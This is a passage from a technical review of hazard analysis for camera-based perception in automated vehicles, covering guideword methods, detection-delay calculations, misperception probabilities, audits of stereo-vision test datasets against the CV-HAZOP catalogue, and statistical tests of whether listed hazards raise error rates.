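Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended the search to the way developers build and train a network. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels. The test case was an underwater vehicle that looks for a dock with its camera, locates it with YOLO (a widely used object detector) and plans a path to it. They defined 11 nodes, the sections to which a team applies guidewords. One entry from each level shows the difference in kind:

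| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Labelling of training images | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person labels an image wrongly | Check of the labels |
| Inside the network | Extraction of image features | Wrong extracting | Loss of image information | An unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | A more suitable type of pooling |

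Qi and colleagues call the results at the two lower levels "latent hazards", since a wrong label cannot cause a collision by itself. They kept several traditional guidewords and added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed". "Perturbed" extends the analysis to attackers, such as someone who contaminates the training data, whom a classical HAZOP would not normally consider.

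The paper's sample tables contain 27 rows, and the complete analysis is in an online repository. Many of the lower-level rows describe ordinary development mistakes with ordinary remedies, such as choosing a suitable learning rate. They do not establish how often an unsuitable pooling layer, for example, would make the robot miss its dock. Optical hazards also get little coverage. The system-level sample lists "corrupted sensor data" as a cause and a reliable camera as the remedy, but does not mention murky water or particles that scatter the robot's own light.

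Connecting the levels was difficult. Qi and colleagues proposed treating entries with the same guideword as possible cause and effect, so that "no localisation" at one level might be related to "no action" at another. They concede that this works only in the ideal case, because experts choose guidewords subjectively and may use different ones for the same cause. They also drew part of a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causal links, but the probabilities were illustrative, and how to obtain real ones remains an open problem.

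### A pedestrian detected too late

The four guideword lists differ most in how they handle time. Molloy and McDermid's list includes "late", which covers a pedestrian detected too late, although none of their 21 lane-centring deviations uses the word. The five perception keywords for the truck, the seven guidewords in the American lane-centring study and the five that Qi and colleagues added include no word for delay. An analyst using one of these three lists would have to record a late detection under "no" or "erroneous", and might never ask how much delay is acceptable.

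The answer depends on speed. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead of a car and stays in its path. The car needs 0.3 seconds from detection to full braking, and then loses 7 metres per second of speed every second. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The distance it needs after detection is

*s* = 0.3 × *v* + *v*² / (2 × 7),

with *v* in metres per second. Whatever remains of the 30 metres is available for delay:

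| Speed | Distance needed after detection | Longest delay without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 17.9 m | 0.9 s |
| 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 2.7 s |
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 10.3 s |

If the camera takes ten pictures a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can miss the pedestrian in eight pictures and still stop about a metre short of her. After nine misses it hits her at 9 kilometres an hour, and after twelve it hits her at 29. At 10 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of the protective truck, it would still stop in time after twelve misses.

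*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) starts from what an outside observer would see the vehicle do wrong. It lists six deviations: the vehicle fails to accelerate, brake or change course when required, or does one of these improperly. In the test scenario, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction and waits at the centre line, while the car should slow down and keep as far to its own side as the lane allows. Experts found three ways the car could endanger the pedestrian and two ways it could endanger its passengers. If the software detects the pedestrian late, more than one of these can occur, because the car first fails to slow down and then brakes hard, which may injure the passengers.

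Working backwards, the CV-HAZOP locations and guidewords suggest optical causes:

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Why the detection comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, occlusion | Part of | The van hides most of her body until she steps forward |
| Medium, transparency | Remote | Fog dims her less as the car gets nearer |
| Light sources, intensity | More | An oncoming car's headlamps dazzle the camera until it has passed |
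| Electronics, exposure | Less | The picture is too dark until the camera adapts |

All four obstacles to detection lessen or disappear as the car gets closer or time passes. An obstacle that persists, such as a costume unlike anything in the training images, is more likely to cause a missed detection ("no") than a delayed one ("late").

Delays that are harmless on their own can together cause a collision. For example, if fog removes 3 per cent of the light per metre and a detector needs at least half the light, it will first detect the pedestrian at about 23 metres, half a second late, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will still stop in time. If the tracking software also needs four more pictures to confirm a new detection, that adds 0.4 seconds. This delay would also be harmless alone, but together the two exceed the limit for stopping in time, and the car hits the pedestrian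 at about 12 kilometres an hour. The truck study allowed only one malfunction or exceeded limit per event, in keeping with ISO 26262, which can exclude such combinations. Bagschik and colleagues warned that allowing two or more malfunctions would significantly increase the number of events.

Software design can also cause delay, and an analyst who traced "late" only to the light and the lens would overlook it. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. According to Molloy and McDermid, the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, and by design it discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road.

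### From missed frames to a crash

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds this dependence on circumstances into its definition of a hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving scenario in which some behaviour of the car would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would produce that behaviour. For example, missing an oncoming car for several frames is part of such a pattern if one's own car is waiting to turn left, while missing a car far away may have no effect.

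Salay and colleagues analysed a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour. A detector checks laser scanner data for vehicles ten times a second, and if the system loses track of the stopped vehicle, the car stops braking. They used a physical model and simulations to find that the worst point for this is 19.65 metres before the stopped vehicle. If the car accelerates for 0.48 seconds from there, or about five frames, even emergency braking can no longer prevent a crash. The tracker keeps following a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash. Even 14 misses may be harmless if they are spread out, because the tracker keeps following the vehicle through short gaps.

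On ordinary scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 14 or more misses is

Σ (from *k* = 14 to 55) C(55, *k*) × 0.067^*k* × 0.933^(55 − *k*) ≈ 0.0000115,

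where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. This is about one approach in 87,000, from a detector that misses the vehicle in roughly one frame out of 19.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues admit that the assumption fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. If a vehicle missed in one frame were missed in all of them, the probability would be 6.7 per cent, nearly 6,000 times higher. The optical cause of a miss therefore matters even when the error rate is the same. Salay and colleagues suggest treating misses due to rain or snow as independent, whereas a car whose surface reflects badly will cause problems throughout the approach.

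They deal with such causes by dividing each driving scenario according to "perception-only conditions", which change the error rate but not what the car ought to do. They recommend taking these conditions from CV-HAZOP and filtering them for the task. CV-HAZOP's general catalogue would thus supply the conditions in which to measure the error rate, and the analysis of the vehicle would determine which errors to count. In the case study, though, they tried only one condition, crowded scenes, which they chose because they assumed crowds would cause more misses.

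The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 4.5 per cent of frames showing crowded scenes, slightly less often than in other scenes. But only 67 crowded frames were available, so the allowance for sampling error raised the figure to 11 per cent. Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of the estimated risk in the final calculation, mainly because there were too few test images. The first need is therefore more images of crowded scenes, although a developer who took the risk figure at face value might try to improve the detector instead.

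Salay and colleagues also assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, with a junction every 500 metres. Under their pessimistic assumptions, the upper limit is one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or 5,000 kilometres of driving. This limit is far too weak to support a claim that a real car is safe, and the case study serves only to show how to do the calculation.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) work backwards from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, using a model of its design to derive the sequences of errors in a single module that would lead to it. Their case study covers automated speed control. The 2023 preprint notes that single errors are often safe, and that somebody has to build and maintain the models. Analyses of several simultaneous failures can become complex enough to need software support.

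### Where to begin

The scene is the best starting point when nobody has chosen the vehicle yet, or when the aim is to collect test images, since a camera can record most visual hazards. Starting from the perception output suits a team that has already chosen its sensors and type of machine learning. Molloy and McDermid recommend waiting until then, so that the analysis reflects the actual design and can lead to requirements for it, including the choice of training data. A narrower study also avoids some of the problems that Guiochet describes. He considers HAZOP results questionable when the study's boundary is too large or poorly defined, or when there are too many or too few guidewords, and he warns that the analysis depends entirely on the choice of parameters.

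Early in a project with many functions, starting from the vehicle's behaviour may take the least work. Graubohm and colleagues write that their six deviations cover all 37 malfunctions from the truck study. With the 108 scenes that the truck study classed as relevant, this would reduce 3,996 combinations to 648 before any filtering. (Their account of the earlier work gives 750 as the number of scenarios left to assess by hand, but in the original paper the experts assessed 1,462 and found 750 hazardous.) However, an analysis that records only the vehicle's behaviour does not show which component to improve. Inaccurate lane detection and a defective wheel, for example, can both make a car swerve into oncoming traffic, so someone has to trace the swerve back to the components later.

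Language models might take over some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that drafts hazard analyses using STPA rather than guidewords. With models from four vendors, it listed between seven and thirteen losses for systems such as automatic emergency braking. The same core losses appeared every time, including death or injury in a collision and damage to property. Any engineer would list these, so the agreement is little evidence of whether the models could find the optical causes of a late detection. The tool's analysis of itself includes the hazard that it might invent or misapply a safety standard.

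Guidewords can be harder to apply when a single learned model turns camera images into driving commands. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) contains a hazard analysis of SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision, language and action. The analysts listed its functions, including commenting on the current driving, paired them with operating scenarios, and rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of each malfunction. Such a model need not produce a separate list of pedestrians to which analysts could apply "late". They can still vary the scene in front of the camera and examine the vehicle's movements, but the handover between perception and decision, where Molloy and McDermid apply their guidewords, may not exist. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, whose method targets designs that mix conventional and learned components, leave modular end-to-end systems to future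 work.

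## Auditing a test dataset against the catalogue

An audit establishes which of the catalogue's hazards appear in a test dataset. The CV-HAZOP team published two audits, both of stereo vision datasets. In 2015 they checked three datasets against 289 entries, and KITTI covered the most, with 76. In 2017 they drew up a stricter checklist of 117 entries, and five datasets together covered 48 of them.

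### Steps of an audit

Both audits follow roughly the same order:

1. State the task and its domain, that is, what the program must compute and in which conditions it must work.
2. Discard the entries of the general catalogue that do not apply.
3. Rewrite the remaining entries so that two analysts would look for the same thing, and merge duplicates.
4. Look for at least one usable test image for each entry.
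5. Record the entries that have no image. Each one is an informal specification for a new test image.

Steps 2 and 3 are the specialisation of the catalogue. They turn a list about vision in general into a checklist for one task.

The task in both audits is to compute a disparity map, an image that gives the disparity of every pixel, from a single pair of pictures, without using earlier or later ones. Because the cameras are aligned, a point in the left picture can only match a point in the same row (the epipolar line) of the right one. The program searches along that row, so it can mistake two similar-looking things for each other only if they lie in the same row. Many entries in the stereo checklist therefore specify that objects must do so.

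The domain is indoor rooms and road scenes, and the 2015 audit explicitly included snow, fog and rain. For simplicity, Zendel and colleagues assumed that the pictures were greyscale and that both cameras exposed at exactly the same instant. These assumptions shorten the list of hazards considerably. For example, a camera that fires a few milliseconds late is a real problem for a moving car, but assuming perfect timing removes that hazard before anyone looks at an image.

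### Specialisation and the two glare entries

In 2015 the experts reworded only about 20 per cent of the relevant entries and considered the rest specific enough. Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues called this a shortcoming, because each analyst had to interpret the general entries and could read the same one quite differently. They wanted the group to agree on one summary per entry that described as precisely as possible what a test image must show. In their experience, the list needs another revision after analysts first use it, because some misunderstandings and duplicates only show up then.

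The glare entries show how much the wording can change. In the general catalogue, entries 481 and 482 both describe glare from an object that is partly shiny and partly dull. Only the last column differs:

| HID | Hazard in the general catalogue | Required image in the stereo checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 481 | Glare disturbs object recognition | A large glare spot hides *different* parts of the object in the left and right pictures |
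| 482 | Glare causes local overexposure | A large glare spot hides the *same* parts of the object in both pictures |

With the general wording, one picture of a gleaming car bonnet might satisfy both entries, but they are separate problems for stereo vision. If the glare hides the same part of the object in both pictures, the program has no texture to match there, and ideally it leaves a hole in the map. If the glare hides different parts, the two bright spots can look like a good match at the wrong distance. Suppose a lamp beside the cameras shines on a flat, glossy panel 10 metres away. The lamp's reflection appears 10 metres behind the panel. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the panel has a disparity of 35 pixels, but the reflection has a disparity of 17.5. A program that matches the reflection in the two pictures will place part of the panel 20 metres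 away.

The distinction also affected the audit. Zendel's dissertation reprints the 2017 paper's supplement, which lists every accepted and disputed image. The analysts accepted one KITTI image and one Middlebury image for entry 482. For entry 481 they accepted only a computer-generated driving scene from the Freiburg dataset, and candidates from three other collections remained disputed.

Wording specialised for one task is of little use for others. An object detector that works on single pictures has no left and right views to compare, so the distinction between 481 and 482 does not apply to it. Each new task needs its own checklist, although Zendel and colleagues suggest using earlier checklists for comparable tasks as templates.

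### Which images count

In 2017 the analysts first looked through a whole dataset for recurring themes and obvious difficulties, such as visible lamps, mirrors, transparent objects, overexposure and large occlusions. They then went through the checklist and looked for an image to match each entry. The image had to meet every condition in the description. The affected part had to have valid ground truth and be large enough to matter; Zendel and colleagues suggest at least 1/64 of the image. If several images qualified, the analysts preferred one that showed only the hazard in question, and otherwise chose the one that showed it most strongly. At least two people examined each dataset.

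The size rule suits a task that scores every pixel better than it suits road safety. In a KITTI picture of 1,242 by 375 pixels, 1/64 of the area is about 7,300 pixels, or a square with sides of 85 pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills that area only within about 7.5 metres of the camera (again with a focal length of 700 pixels). A patch of glare just large enough to hide her at 30 metres would be far too small to count.

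The ground truth rule introduces a bias, because many hazards disturb the laser scanner too and the reference data tend to be missing where those hazards occur. In the 2015 audit, KITTI had ground truth for 45.7 per cent of all pixels, but for only 37.4 per cent of those in the areas that the experts had marked as hazardous. For the 2014 Middlebury images, which came from a laboratory, the figures were 96.9 and 91.2 per cent. Computer-generated images have no such gaps, so analysts who follow the rule can reject a hazard that is plainly visible in a real street scene and accept a rendered version of it.

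### The 2015 audit

Six computer vision experts, some of them new to CV-HAZOP, sorted the 947 entries. They judged 552 not applicable to the stereo task and 289 relevant. They could not decide about the other 106, which required more background knowledge than the existing images provided.

The experts then divided the 289 entries evenly and searched three datasets. Two came from Middlebury, a long-running stereo benchmark of indoor scenes, and the third was KITTI. The annotation software presented the images in random order so that file order would not influence which examples people chose.

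Hazard coverage is the share of relevant entries for which a dataset has at least one usable image:

coverage = entries with a usable image / relevant entries

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Coverage of the 289 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Zendel and colleagues found it unsurprising that KITTI contained the most hazards, since it is the largest of the three datasets and was recorded in the least controlled surroundings. Its recording flaws, such as motion blur and reflections on the windscreen, also count as hazards. But KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 and only a third more hazards, so size explains little of the difference between them.

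Most of the hazards found involve overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion. All three datasets lack many effects of the medium and the sensor, and many that arise when several light sources interact. The three counts overlap by an unknown amount, so the datasets together contain somewhere between 76 and 167 of the hazards (26 to 58 per cent).

The experts marked hazards in 62 of the 194 KITTI pairs, but the other 132 may also contain some. Each expert only had to find one example of each hazard per dataset, because marking every occurrence would have taken too much work for a proof of concept.

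### The 2017 audit

For the second audit, Zendel and colleagues surveyed 28 stereo datasets from two decades and selected those that were public, had ground truth and contained at least ten test images. This left all the Middlebury and KITTI datasets and three newer collections: HCI (difficult road scenes), Sintel (scenes from an animated fantasy film) and Freiburg (computer-generated road and film scenes). They left out one part of Freiburg, in which objects fly about at random, because they judged it too chaotic to examine in a reasonable time.

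The audit also left out SYNTHIA and Oxford RobotCar, which were too new and too large to process. SYNTHIA contains rendered driving scenes in various weather conditions, and RobotCar contains recordings of the same route through Oxford, driven throughout the year. Both were likely to contain weather hazards, so readers should consider their omission when interpreting any figures for the medium.

The group left out most temporal hazards and started with a list of about 750 entries. It quickly dismissed many as irrelevant to stereo vision and discussed the remaining 350 one by one. Some of these were too extreme for the domain and many duplicated others, so the final checklist had 117 entries.

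The analysts recorded 76 finds. This number has nothing to do with KITTI's 76 in 2015. It is the sum over the five collections (16 each for HCI, Freiburg and Sintel, 14 each for KITTI and Middlebury), so it counts some hazards more than once. The number of different hazards was 48. Another 50 appeared in none of the collections, which leaves

117 − 48 − 50 = 19.

These 19 appear to be the entries with only disputed images. The analysts removed such entries from the evaluation because they lacked ground truth for the candidate images, considered the affected area too small, or disagreed among themselves. The supplement's tables nearly match the sum. They list 47 entries with an accepted image, 21 with only disputed images and 49 with none. Two of the 21 (entries 6 and 259) are also in the paper's list of missing cases, which reduces the disputed group to 19. That leaves a discrepancy of one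 entry between those found and those missing.

Sorted by location, the 117 entries look like this:

| Location | Entries | Accepted image | Only disputed images | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Object | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Objects | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Optomechanics | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Electronics | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 0 | – | – | – |

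The datasets cover lamps fairly well but do not cover the camera's electronics at all. One likely reason is that people who record a dataset choose a good camera, calibrate it and discard spoiled pictures, which removes many camera hazards before publication. The algorithm has no entries in the checklist, presumably because a picture cannot show that a program's models are incomplete.

How the analysts treat disputed images can change the ranking of the datasets. The following counts also come from the supplement:

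| Collection | Entries with an accepted image | Further entries with a disputed image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCI | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Freiburg | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Middlebury | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Sintel | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| KITTI | 14 | 7 | 21 |

The five collections have almost the same number of hazards when only accepted images are counted. If disputed images were also counted, HCI would have about twice as many hazards as any other collection. The supplement does not give the reason for each dispute, so it is unclear whether HCI offers more variety or mostly borderline cases.

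### What the datasets lacked

Zendel and colleagues borrow three categories from software testing. A positive test is an ordinary case that should cause no problems. A border case is at the edge of what the specification covers, but the program should still produce a meaningful result. A negative test is outside the specification, so the program should fail in a defined way, for instance by marking an area of the disparity map as invalid. Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing entries as suggestions for new datasets, half of them border cases and half negative tests. The table lists them in shortened form with their identifiers.

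| Location | Missing border cases | Missing negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | A lamp and its reflection in one row (6); evenly spaced lamps in one row (12); a long, thin lamp such as a neon tube (63); a projected pattern that causes different moiré patterns in the two pictures (107) | None listed |
| Medium | Particles in one half of the scene only (259) | A cloud of pollen or small leaves across the whole scene (245) |
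| Object | Two objects of different sizes that look identical (310); an object that grows or shrinks during the exposure (341); a shiny object that mirrors things in its own row (479); two entangled, partly transparent objects (523) | An opaque object inside a transparent one that distorts it (504) |
| Objects | The camera's own reflection beside things that resemble it (694); a rainbow effect in mist (754); coloured rings, as on an oil slick (758) | A concave mirror with an upside-down view (695); a camera between two facing mirrors (719) |
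| Optomechanics | A field of view above 135 degrees (803); a lens hood that blocks the corners (918); dirt spread differently on the two lenses (926); large moiré patterns that differ between the pictures (1091) | Identical left and right pictures (790); dust or dried mud on one lens (916); a cracked lens (921); rolling-shutter distortion (933); colour fringes (955); dark corners in a scene with many close objects (983); one camera out of focus (1094); ghost copies from reflections between lenses (1105) |
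| Electronics | None listed | Strongly rectangular pixels (1162); strong fixed noise in good light (1166); a negative image from one camera (1261); a wrong brightness scale (1265) |

Half of the 32 entries concern the camera. The supplement contains further entries without an image, including a snowflake close to the lens (entry 266) and a pair of pictures in which one is largely overexposed while the other still shows plenty of detail (entry 1120).

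Whether a case is a border case or a negative test depends on the domain, as Zendel and colleagues acknowledge. They class dried mud on one lens as a negative test, so a program need not produce a usable result for the affected area. But mud is an ordinary working condition for a delivery van in winter, so a manufacturer might reasonably treat it as a border case and require a usable result.

### Why 26 and 41 per cent cannot be compared

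The coverage figures from the two audits are

76 / 289 = 26% for KITTI in 2015, and

48 / 117 = 41% for all five collections in 2017.

The two figures don't show that stereo datasets improved in two years, because one describes a single dataset and the other a group. Measured on KITTI alone, coverage fell. In 2017 the two KITTI datasets together covered 14 of 117 entries, or 12 per cent, less than half of the 2015 figure, although the second dataset had added 200 image pairs with ground truth. Coverage fell because the checklist had changed, since no images had been removed.

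Specialising the catalogue changes the number of entries, and it can also change how many of them a dataset covers. Suppose that a list has ten entries, four of which describe underexposure in different ways. A dataset that contains those four and two others covers 60 per cent of the list. If the analysts merge the four into one, the same dataset covers three of seven entries, or 43 per cent. Splitting an entry can also lower coverage. When a single glare entry became two precise requirements, a dataset with one kind of glare went from full to half coverage of glare.

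Some entries can be traced from one audit to the other. The journal version of the 2015 study, which also appears in Zendel's dissertation, gives the identifiers of 19 hazards that the experts had found in Middlebury and KITTI. The 2017 audit covered these datasets and others, but only nine of the 19 hazards have an accepted image in that audit. Three have only disputed images, and five are no longer in the checklist, probably because they duplicated other entries. The remaining two, entries 479 and 1120, count as missing. In the general catalogue, entry 479 concerns a highly reflective object whose reflections a program mistakes for real things. The stereo checklist adds that the object must mirror things in its own row, and the analysts found no such image.

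The choice of domain also affects the result. Zendel and colleagues write that they selected the domain in 2017 with the test datasets in mind. Middlebury and KITTI show indoor rooms and streets, so a domain that included farm tracks or tunnels would probably have given lower coverage.

In the 2015 paper, Zendel and colleagues present coverage as a measure of completeness for comparing datasets. This is reasonable if the same analysts apply the same checklist to each dataset under the same rules. A coverage percentage means little when quoted without its checklist. The journal version, however, states that the audit was not designed to compare the quality of the datasets.

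### What full coverage would leave untested

Even a dataset with an image for each of the 117 entries would be a weak test. One image is enough to cover an entry, and one success proves little. Suppose that a program fails on a share *p* of all scenes with a certain hazard. The probability that it passes *n* randomly chosen images of that hazard is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A program that fails on half of these scenes will pass a single image half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 images without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For 117 entries, that is 6,903 images. Zendel and colleagues agree that one image per hazard is not enough for representative statistics. They recommend series of images in which a hazard gradually becomes more severe, so that a tester can find the severity at which the program fails.

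The accepted image may also represent its entry poorly. For fog or haze (entry 183), the only image in the supplement comes from Sintel, an animated fantasy film. It counts towards the 41 per cent, but a developer of motorway software would learn little from it. In other cases, one image covers several entries. A single Sintel frame covers both "near objects are out of focus" and "distant objects are out of focus", so if a program fails on it, the tester cannot tell which of the two caused the failure.

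The 2015 coverage calculation excluded the 106 entries that the experts could not judge from images. Counting them as relevant but untested would reduce KITTI's coverage from 26 to 19 per cent (76 of 395). In 2017 the treatment of the 19 disputed entries makes an even larger difference. Coverage is 41 per cent if they count as missing, 49 per cent if the analysts remove them from the list, and 57 per cent if they count as found.

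Both audits largely exclude hazards that develop over time, because the task allows only a single pair of pictures. They include motion blur, which one picture can show, but not a flickering lamp or a camera that adapts slowly to a tunnel exit. An audit of separate image pairs therefore cannot show whether a dataset contains a hazard that lasts long enough to cause a crash.

An entry without an image also doesn't prove that the dataset lacks the hazard. HCI and Sintel each have more than a thousand images, and people searching for 117 hazards can easily overlook one. Zendel and colleagues mention a quicker method, inspecting only the images on which algorithms score worst. They warn that this makes the result depend on the chosen error measure and carries over any repetition in the dataset.

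Finally, the measure gives every entry the same weight. Fog and a camera between two facing mirrors each contribute 1/117, or about 0.9 percentage points, regardless of how often they occur on the road or how much damage they could do. This makes the figure easy to inflate. Dataset makers could raise coverage from 41 to 44 per cent without adding any scenes by editing existing stereo pairs to use the left picture twice (entry 790), invert one picture (1261) and distort the brightness scale (1265). Coverage is therefore a poor target, and they would do better to work from the list of missing cases, starting with those that matter for their vehicle.

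### Dataset requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

Both audits concern datasets from 2016 or earlier, and carmakers now face broader demands on their data. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, it addresses risks including worse performance in scenarios that the training data did not represent. They work at the chip maker Qualcomm, and their framework is an interpretation of the specification, not part of it. They consider existing standards high-level guidance and want to turn the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements. Each requirement should be traceable from a safety goal for the AI system to a figure for the dataset and to evidence that the dataset meets it.

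Large automotive datasets already come with numerical requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues describe two main types. Annotation requirements specify, for example, a minimum number of different traffic signs, or labels for whether an object is hidden. Environmental requirements specify how much data to collect in different countries and weather, by day and by night, in cities and on motorways. These categories are much coarser than a hazard checklist. A dataset can meet a quota for rain at night without an image of an oncoming car's headlamps beside their reflection on the wet road. A specialised CV-HAZOP entry could supply that detail, and a requirement based on it would also need a minimum number of images.

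Developers also use a data flywheel. Software flags wrong predictions or labels from cars in use, people or programs correct the labels, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026, Tesla's version had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Unlike the two audits, this approach reflects how often situations really occur. However, a person or program has to notice an error first. If a camera misses a grey trailer in fog and nothing happens, the software may not flag the scene. Analysts with a checklist can look for such a scene before any car has reported it.

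Abbaspour and colleagues describe data collection as a series of decisions that should minimise the distance driven while maximising the *joint* coverage of the required conditions. Joint coverage is far more demanding than the measure in the stereo audits, which counts each hazard separately. Suppose that a developer wants every one of the 117 hazards by day and by night, in four kinds of weather and on three types of road. That makes

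117 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,808 combinations,

and with 59 images for each, 165,672 images. Some combinations are impossible, such as low sun at night, but most are not. No team is likely to collect them all, so it has to decide which combinations are common or dangerous enough to include, and the catalogue contains neither frequencies nor severities.

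## Checking that listed hazards lower performance

Hazard coverage is only useful if the listed hazards make vision algorithms fail. The experts wrote the entries from experience and imagination, and some are far-fetched. In 2015 Zendel and colleagues therefore ran six stereo algorithms on the images from their first audit and compared the errors in hazardous areas with those elsewhere. In the 2017 journal version, they repeated the analysis and added significance tests. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate was 7 to 131 per cent higher in the hazardous areas than in the images as a whole.

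### Four masks

During the audit, the experts had drawn 236 outlines around hazards in 98 image pairs. If an algorithm makes more errors inside the outlines than on average, the hazards may be the cause. But the annotated images might also be harder throughout than the rest, or small areas might give unusual error rates, particularly where much of the ground truth is missing. To separate these effects, the team scored each algorithm on four sets of pixels, called masks.

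| Mask | Pixels that count | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Those inside the hand-drawn outline of the hazard | Annotated images only |
| Box | Those in a box around the outline | Annotated images only |
| Random boxes | Those in boxes of the same size at random positions, 100 for each hazard | Annotated images only |
| Whole image | All except a strip at the left edge | All images |

The strip is excluded because the right-hand camera does not capture everything at the left edge of the left-hand picture, so an algorithm has nothing to match there.

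The whole image and the random boxes differ in which images are used and how large the scored areas are, but neither mask selects for hazards. Similar error rates would therefore suggest that image choice and area size have little effect. A random box and the box around a hazard have the same size and lie in the same image, so only their position differs. This makes them the fairest comparison for deciding whether the marked places are difficult. Comparing the box with the outline tests whether the exact shape matters, which is useful to know because a box takes less time to draw. The team published error ratios for the comparison between the outline and the whole image, which combines all these differences.

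### What counts as an error

Let *g* be the ground truth disparity of a pixel and *d* the disparity that the algorithm computes. The error rate for a mask is

*e* = (number of pixels where *d* is missing or |*d* − *g*| ≥ 2) / (number of pixels),

where both counts include only pixels inside the mask that have a valid *g*. Anyone who repeats the experiment should note two inconsistencies in the paper. The text describes errors of more than 2 pixels, but the formula also counts an error of exactly 2. Taken literally, the printed formula would also count every pixel without ground truth as an error, although the text rules this out.

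The team deliberately chose a coarse threshold, to separate pixels that the algorithm had matched roughly correctly from those it had not. For a car, this threshold allows larger distance errors at long range than at short range. With the pair of cameras from the earlier examples, if the disparity is 1.9 pixels too small, an object 10 metres away is measured at 10.6 metres and one 50 metres away at 69 metres, and both count as correct.

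Missing values count as errors, so an algorithm that rightly leaves a hole in the disparity map scores no better than one that reports a wrong distance. This conflicts with the idea of a negative test. Three of the six algorithms (SAD, CEN and SGBM in the table below) include a filter that deletes results in areas with little texture. A blank wall therefore raises their error rates even if they never report a false distance for it.

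### Error ratios

The table gives the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for the whole image.

| Algorithm | How it finds matches | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Compares brightness in small blocks | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| CEN | Compares patterns of lighter and darker pixels | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| SGBM | Also penalises sudden changes in disparity | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
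| CVF | Smooths the matching scores but preserves edges | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| PM | Fits small slanted surfaces to the scene | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| SCAA | Combines matching scores from several image resolutions | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and their median is about 1.6. If an algorithm gets 10 per cent of all pixels wrong, a ratio of 1.6 means it gets 16 per cent wrong inside the outlines. The 2015 conference paper has the same ratios for Middlebury 2014 and slightly different ones for the other two datasets. Its ratios range from 1.05 to 2.23 across all three.

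A poor algorithm can still have a low ratio. For example, one that fails on 40 per cent of pixels everywhere would have a ratio of 1. The team reports that the newer and more complex algorithms generally made fewer errors and had smaller absolute differences between the outlines and the whole image.

The true contrast between hazardous and ordinary areas is probably larger than these ratios, because the whole image includes both the outlined areas and hazards that nobody outlined.

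### The significance test

Even without any real effect, some outlines would happen to lie on difficult places. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether chance could explain the differences. This test makes no assumption about the shape of the underlying distribution, and it let them combine the three datasets. It has four steps:

1. For each image pair, subtract the error rate under one mask from the error rate under the other.
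2. Discard differences of zero and rank the remaining *N* by size, ignoring the sign, so that the smallest has rank 1.
3. Give each rank the sign of its difference and add them up. The sum is *W*.
4. Divide *W* by its standard deviation, √(*N*(*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1) / 6). The result is *z*.

If the two masks were equally difficult, positive and negative ranks would tend to cancel out and *z* would be close to zero. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time. Suppose an algorithm makes more errors inside the outline in eight of ten images, and the two exceptions have the smallest differences. The positive ranks, 3 to 10, add up to 52 and the negative ones to 3, so *W* is 49. The standard deviation is √385, or about 19.6, so *z* is 2.5, which is significant.

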